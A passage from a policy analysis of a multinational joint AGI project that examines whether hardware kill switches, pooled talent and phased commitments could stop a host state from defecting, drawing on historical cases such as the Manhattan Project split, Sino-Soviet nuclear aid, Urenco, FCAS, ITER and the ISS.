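Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to stop a secret, non-state group with a budget of about a billion dollars. A government openly unlocking its own chips is the hardest case. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that such a government could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws, then apply whatever they found to all its chips.

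Ansari considers it economically implausible for a host, even a state, to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a weakness that someone adds during design or manufacture. That risk is a particular problem if the United States hosts the project, because American companies design most AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for suspicious countries to trust a lock. They could design it together and justify every choice to one another, or they could put two security processors on each device, one from each bloc, and stop the device if the results differ. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives a precedent for such work between rivals, a 1988 joint experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions.

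Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, and would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000. But if only one device were compromised, they would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, and one might be all that a host needed to take the model.

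Ansari argues that locks need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and checks that nuclear inspectors use. That standard is sensible for secret cheating, but it does little against a host that has announced it is leaving, because its partners already know what it is doing.

#### Buying new chips

The host could also leave the locked chips unused and buy others. Suppose the three countries' supply grows 3.3-fold a year and the host can still buy 60 percent of the new chips. The host starts with 20 working units against the others' 40, catches up after about seven months, and has a 62 percent chance of winning after about 15 months. If AGI is further away than that, even perfect kill switches only delay the host's departure from an equal project.

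The partners could impose a chip embargo on a member that left, but they would need help from Taiwan, which isn't a founder in Forethought's plan. Stockpiles of unlocked chips would weaken the embargo, so Aarne and Petrie want an international registry of factories, chips and data centres.

#### Why would a host accept the locks?

A kill switch that protects the partners also gives them power over the host. They could threaten to turn off the host's half of the project during a trade dispute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state might also add a hidden flaw that slows another country's research by causing small, unpredictable errors.

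Ansari thinks sovereignty is the main obstacle to remote disablement, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a country's reactors. A milder penalty might be easier to accept. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that slow down by degrees, since a full shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. A joint project could use a similar mechanism to slow disputed chips while inspectors investigated, and reserve full shutdown for a seizure.

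### Can a project hold on to its researchers?

Shared talent could be a stronger tie than shared hardware, because a host can seize chips but can't make researchers work well for it. Suppose computing power and talent count equally, so that at r = 2 each side's odds are proportional to its chips multiplied by its researchers. If the host seizes its half of the chips and 60 percent of the researchers follow it, its chance of winning is still 69 percent. If only 40 percent follow, its chance is 50 percent and it stays. Leaving becomes worthwhile when about 52 percent follow.

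Contracts could make researchers slower to follow a government that left the project. The project might require a year's notice, or hold part of their pay until the work was finished. But the departing government could tell its own courts to ignore these contracts, and the main laboratory would probably be on its territory. Holding the delayed pay in another member country would help, although a patriotic or well-paid researcher might give it up.

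Pooling talent also conflicts with security. Belfield notes that many government facilities admit only citizens. If the American half of the project worked that way, foreign scientists might never enter it. The host would then keep a complete team of its own that could carry on without the others.

### Learning inside the project

Members who work together learn from each other, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. Suppose the partners' methods are at first half as effective as the host's. Before they pool any chips, their 40 units do the work of 20, and together they would win against the host 10 percent of the time. If they learn the host's methods and still have all their chips, their chance rises to 31 percent.

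The host's chance falls from 90 to 69 percent as a result. Learning gives the partners more reason to leave late, but it also gives the host a reason to leave early, before it has taught them much, or not to join at all. Pooling the partners' chips limits the danger that they will leave late, since a country that knows how to build a frontier model still can't do so without computing power.

The usual defence against leaks is to give each scientist only part of the work, but that would reduce the benefit of bringing good people together. Knowledge of the locks themselves would be the hardest to restrict, because every member would want its own experts to inspect them, and those experts would learn where the locks were weakest.

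### Why members might hold back

A country that has given up all its chips and hosts none has no good alternative to staying in the project. The host could then cut that country's benefits to almost nothing, and the country would still do no better by leaving. This hold-up problem makes allies reluctant to contribute, and a small state might refuse to join because of it even if it never intended to race.

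Shared kill switches would give such a state some protection, because the host would need its partners' cooperation to keep the chips running. The state could also hurt the project by withdrawing key staff. But carrying out either threat would damage the state's own stake, so the threats might deter a large breach of faith better than a series of small ones.

Members could also join but secretly keep their best resources for themselves. In the example, the host would need 31 undeclared units at home to win often enough to make leaving worthwhile even if the locks worked. That is over half of what it owned at the start and would be difficult to hide. Belfield similarly argues that as the joint investment grows, a member becomes less likely to have a secret project of the same size.

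Talent is harder to verify than compute, because a government could send 500 competent engineers and keep its 20 best scientists at home on supposedly commercial work. If each member suspected the others of this, each would have less reason to send its own best people, and the project might become too weak to be worth staying in.

### Committing in phases

Belfield would build up the partnership in five phases. Members would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. The pilot would build a cluster and train one frontier model. If it went well, members would fund larger clusters, with a decision every one to two years. They would bring in the remaining national and company projects only after that, by selling advanced chips to the partnership first and perhaps later only to it. Finally, they might seek agreements with rivals.

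This reduces what any member risks at the start and lets the members test their locks on a small cluster. In the table, the host adds 10 units at a time, the partners together add another 10, and half of the pool is always in the host's territory. The table also assumes that the kill switches work.

| Units committed by each side | Host's chance if it leaves | Partners' chance if they leave together |
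|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 61% | 20% |
| 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 30 | 36% | 3% |
| 40 | 20% | 0% |

The first 10 units already lower the host's chance to just below 62 percent, the level at which it would leave. But if the locks fail, its chance stays at 69 percent in every phase, so there is little point in expanding the project before the locks are ready.

Even with phasing, the host is reluctant to start. A host that foresees the later phases knows that its outside option is strongest before the first commitment. To join willingly, it would need either a stake worth about 0.57 or a reason to fear a race more than the example assumes.

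*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint project could pause before its next phase if any member had serious concerns about safety or security. This would reassure a member that feared exploitation. But a member preparing to leave could use the pause to gain time, so the others would need to keep inspecting its laboratories during it.

The largest difficulty may be how long pooling takes. Four rounds of commitment at Belfield's pace would take four to eight years, and his plan leaves members' own programs in place until near the end. If AGI came sooner, the project might still be small enough for its host to leave with most of its chips.

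## What happened when states left or were shut out of earlier joint projects?

The United States hosted nearly all of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and shut out its British partners in 1946. Cases like this are the best available evidence of how a joint AGI project might break up.

| State | How it lost or gave up access | What it did next | Time taken |
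|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The United States banned nuclear sharing in August 1946 | Tested a bomb in October 1952 | 6 years |
| China | The Soviet Union refused it a sample bomb in June 1959 | Tested a bomb in October 1964 | 5 years |
| Pakistan | Never a partner; A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs in December 1975 | Tested bombs in May 1998 | 22 years, though it could probably have built one after about 10 |
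| France | A joint fighter project collapsed in June 2026 | Plans to fly its own fighter by 2040 | 14 years, if it keeps to the plan |
| United States | Left the ITER fusion project in 1999 | Rejoined in 2003 | Built no rival |

In both nuclear partnerships, the stronger partner ended the cooperation and the weaker one wanted more of it. This resembles the worked example, in which the front-runner leaves and the laggard would rather stay. But the United States and the Soviet Union already had the bomb when they ended the cooperation, so they were protecting a lead rather than risking a race they might lose.

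### Britain and the McMahon Act

In 1940 the British atomic bomb program was larger and more advanced than the American one. Two years later Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that the country's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and urged a merger while Britain still had something to offer. The two programs merged in August 1943.

The McMahon Act of August 1946 banned sharing nuclear information, even with close allies. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, gives several reasons for American secrecy. The Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union. A spy scandal in Canada had damaged trust in British security. American officials also knew that scientists returning from the Manhattan Project made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, and they saw no benefit in helping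 it.

British ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build an atomic bomb anyway. Exclusion can't explain the whole decision, because they had approved a plutonium plant in December 1945, before the McMahon Act existed. They went ahead knowing the country couldn't afford the program, and no spending ministers attended the meeting. The program took about 11 percent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to UK Defence Journal. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later explained that Britain couldn't rely on American protection before NATO existed. He wanted a deterrent that Britain controlled, even if other countries had one too.

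Much of Britain's ability to build a bomb alone came from its part in the joint project. Its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and the British design followed the American plutonium bomb as closely as possible. But the Americans had kept them out of the plants that made plutonium, so to make its own, Britain drew on reactor and chemistry research its scientists had done in Montreal. Its production reactors at Windscale made less plutonium than planned because of faulty design calculations, and the program barely had enough for the first test. The American restrictions probably slowed Britain's program, but they didn't stop it.

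Exclusion may also have made the program more dangerous. The United States wouldn't supply helium for weapons work, so Britain cooled the reactors with air. In October 1957 one reactor caught fire while its operators were releasing energy stored in the graphite, and radioactive material escaped. The Americans had encountered the graphite problem first, but they had shared some advice about it in 1948, so secrecy was at most part of the cause.

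Britain and the United States still needed each other for uranium. At the end of the war, a trust they ran together controlled 97 percent of the world's supply, and from March 1946 they divided new ore equally. Britain's growing stockpile was the main reason the United States reopened talks. In 1948 the United States agreed to share limited technical information and received two years of ore from the Congo. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, it offered Britain the use of American bombs if Britain gave up making its own. Britain refused to depend on another country for such a weapon.

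The United States and Britain resumed nuclear weapons cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The test probably helped persuade the United States, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had also made it keener to work with allies.

Membership may have mattered less than the British case suggests. The Soviet Union never belonged to the Manhattan Project, yet it tested a bomb three years before Britain. It devoted far more people and money to building one than Britain did, and it had spies inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos.

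### China after Soviet help ended

In a letter of 20 June 1959, Soviet leaders explained their refusal to give China the sample atomic bomb and design data it had requested (translated in Wilson Center, *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959). They wrote that Western countries might abandon talks on a nuclear test ban if they found out about the transfer. They also said that the design data could wait because China would need at least two more years to produce fissionable material, and that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in the meantime.

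Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, put more weight on politics. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave nuclear help in 1954 and again in 1957 because he needed or had just received Mao Zedong's support in power struggles at home. By 1959 his position was secure. China had shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, in 1958 without consulting him, and he feared that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons.

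According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, Khrushchev hesitated at first to share nuclear technology with China because doing so could weaken Soviet military superiority within the socialist bloc. He valued exclusivity, but for several years he valued Mao's support more. A leader's political needs can hold a joint project together, but the project becomes vulnerable when those needs change.

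Soviet aid had given China a research reactor, trained specialists, and help with enriching uranium and designing warheads. Some of China's knowledge came from elsewhere. Qian Sanqiang, who founded the China Institute of Atomic Energy, had studied in France for more than a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The last Soviet nuclear advisers left China by August 1960. Many projects stalled because equipment hadn't arrived or nobody knew how to finish them. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China's nuclear program considerably but came far too late to stop it. China kept the program going even during a catastrophic famine.

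American officials misjudged how far China's nuclear program had got. They expected its first device to use plutonium and were startled that it used enriched uranium, according to the National Security Archive. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that American intelligence didn't believe had been running long enough to produce it.

China, like Britain, did not accept a partner's protection as a substitute for its own bomb. If governments felt the same way about AGI, they would value control over the joint project's system much more than a promise of access to it.

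### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their joint company became Urenco. It uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter atoms needed for fuel or bombs separate from the heavier ones. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. When he went home in December 1975, he took centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

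Pakistan had already decided to seek a bomb, but Khan's designs gave it a way to enrich uranium that it would have struggled to find alone. It couldn't make many of the precision parts, so it bought them from European companies. The suppliers had little leverage over Pakistan because governments were slow to control the sales. By most accounts, Pakistan could build a bomb by the mid-1980s.

India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan wanted to match its rival, so coming second was enough. Centrifuges also made the attempt affordable, since they use much less electricity than the older enrichment method of pumping gas through membranes.

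Urenco's owners stayed together for more than half a century, so the company would have passed the internal-stability test throughout. Yet A. Q. Khan, who had worked for one of its subcontractors, helped Pakistan become a nuclear power, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### The Franco-German-Spanish fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. The plan combined a new fighter with drones and a "combat cloud" to link them. In June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed to scrap the fighter (Rinke 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*).

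People disagree about who ended FCAS. *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) describes a German withdrawal. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blames the companies, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, was supposed to lead work on the aircraft and wanted effective control over it. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, objected to losing influence. France also needed a plane that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither.

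Splitting the cost equally may have made matters worse, because only Dassault's side was confident that it could build the whole aircraft. A €3.2 billion contract in December 2022 was divided evenly among the three states, according to 20 Minutes' *Paris conclut un accord sur le futur avion de combat européen* (2022). The same article called a purely national project inconceivable, because experts put the cost of the full system at €100 billion.

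France is now attempting the fighter alone. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, says his company and its French partners, Safran for engines and Thales for electronics, could develop it for "well below" €50 billion, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). That estimate covers less than the €100 billion figure did, and Trappier had an incentive to sound confident while he was bargaining for control. Spread over the 14 years to 2040, €50 billion would be about €3.6 billion a year, a little under 6 percent of France's planned 2027 defence budget.

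Nobody can tell yet whether he is right. France plans a prototype phase from 2027 and full development from 2029, according to UA.News' *France plans to begin NGF fighter development in 2029*. The partners once expected a demonstrator to fly in 2026, but Trappier has since suggested 2031 or 2032.

Dassault already had most of its ability when it joined the project. Guillot's *SCAF* reports that the company spent more than a year of earlier negotiations trying to keep its lead role and protect its patents, particularly on flight controls and stealth. But France did gain something from the joint work. Its air force chief, Jérôme Bellanger, told parliament that progress on stealth, drones and the combat cloud would carry over to the national program.

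Joint fighter projects can break up even though the prize is not winner-take-all, since several countries sell advanced fighters. Control seems to have mattered more than cost. France behaved similarly in talks with the United Arab Emirates, which had reportedly offered about €3.5 billion towards an upgraded Rafale in return for more access to sensitive technology. The talks collapsed, and the two sides reached a narrower agreement in October 2026, according to Defence24's *France refused to share Rafale F5 secrets*.

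Germany is in a weaker position. Pistorius said in November that German industry couldn't build such an aircraft alone, according to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). He expects to decide by the end of March 2027 between joining the British, Italian and Japanese fighter program and backing a new European project led by Airbus. Germany's dependence on partners gave it a reason to keep the partnership going, but that wasn't enough to keep France in, which had a domestic supplier for every major part. The two countries still plan to work together on the combat cloud, because their aircraft will have to communicate in a war.

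### Projects without an exclusive prize

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The United States helped to design it but left in 1999, after Congress refused to keep paying. The remaining partners cut the estimated cost roughly in half, and the United States rejoined the negotiations in 2003. It hadn't tried to build an equivalent machine in the meantime.

We would expect this from the exit formula. Each of the six members outside Europe pays about 9 percent of the construction cost and has access to the technology the project develops. One member's use of that knowledge takes nothing from the others, so the United States saved money by leaving but had no prospect of a larger share of anything. Members can also run their own fusion programs alongside ITER, whereas a joint AGI project would have to restrict rival work.

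Mutual dependence has done more to keep the partners together on the International Space Station. The Russian section provides much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and the American section supplies power to the Russian one. In July 2022, five months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia announced that it would leave after 2024. The following year it agreed to stay until 2028. It had no replacement station ready, so it would have gained little by leaving.

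China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and since 2011 American law has largely barred NASA from working with the country. China had planned its own station since 1992, so its ambition didn't come from being excluded. It finished that station in 2022 without any experience inside the international project.

### Limits of the comparison

There are only a few cases, and they are well known because most ended in a nuclear test or a public quarrel. A state that lost its partners and quietly gave up would be much harder to find, so the list probably exaggerates how often states succeed alone. Britain, China and Pakistan also knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, while a state that left a joint project before anyone had built AGI would have no proof that AGI was possible.

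None of these states left a working project to beat it to an exclusive prize. Britain and China lost their partners' help, Pakistan never belonged to Urenco, and the United States left ITER to save money. France comes closest to fitting that description, but it can succeed even if other countries finish their fighters first.

The first state to build an atomic bomb could not expect lasting dominance over every other state. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. Britain was the third country to test a bomb and China the fifth, and both still got a deterrent. A state that finished late in a winner-take-all race to AGI would get nothing, so we can infer little from the success of latecomers to the bomb about what a state that fell behind in such a race would do.
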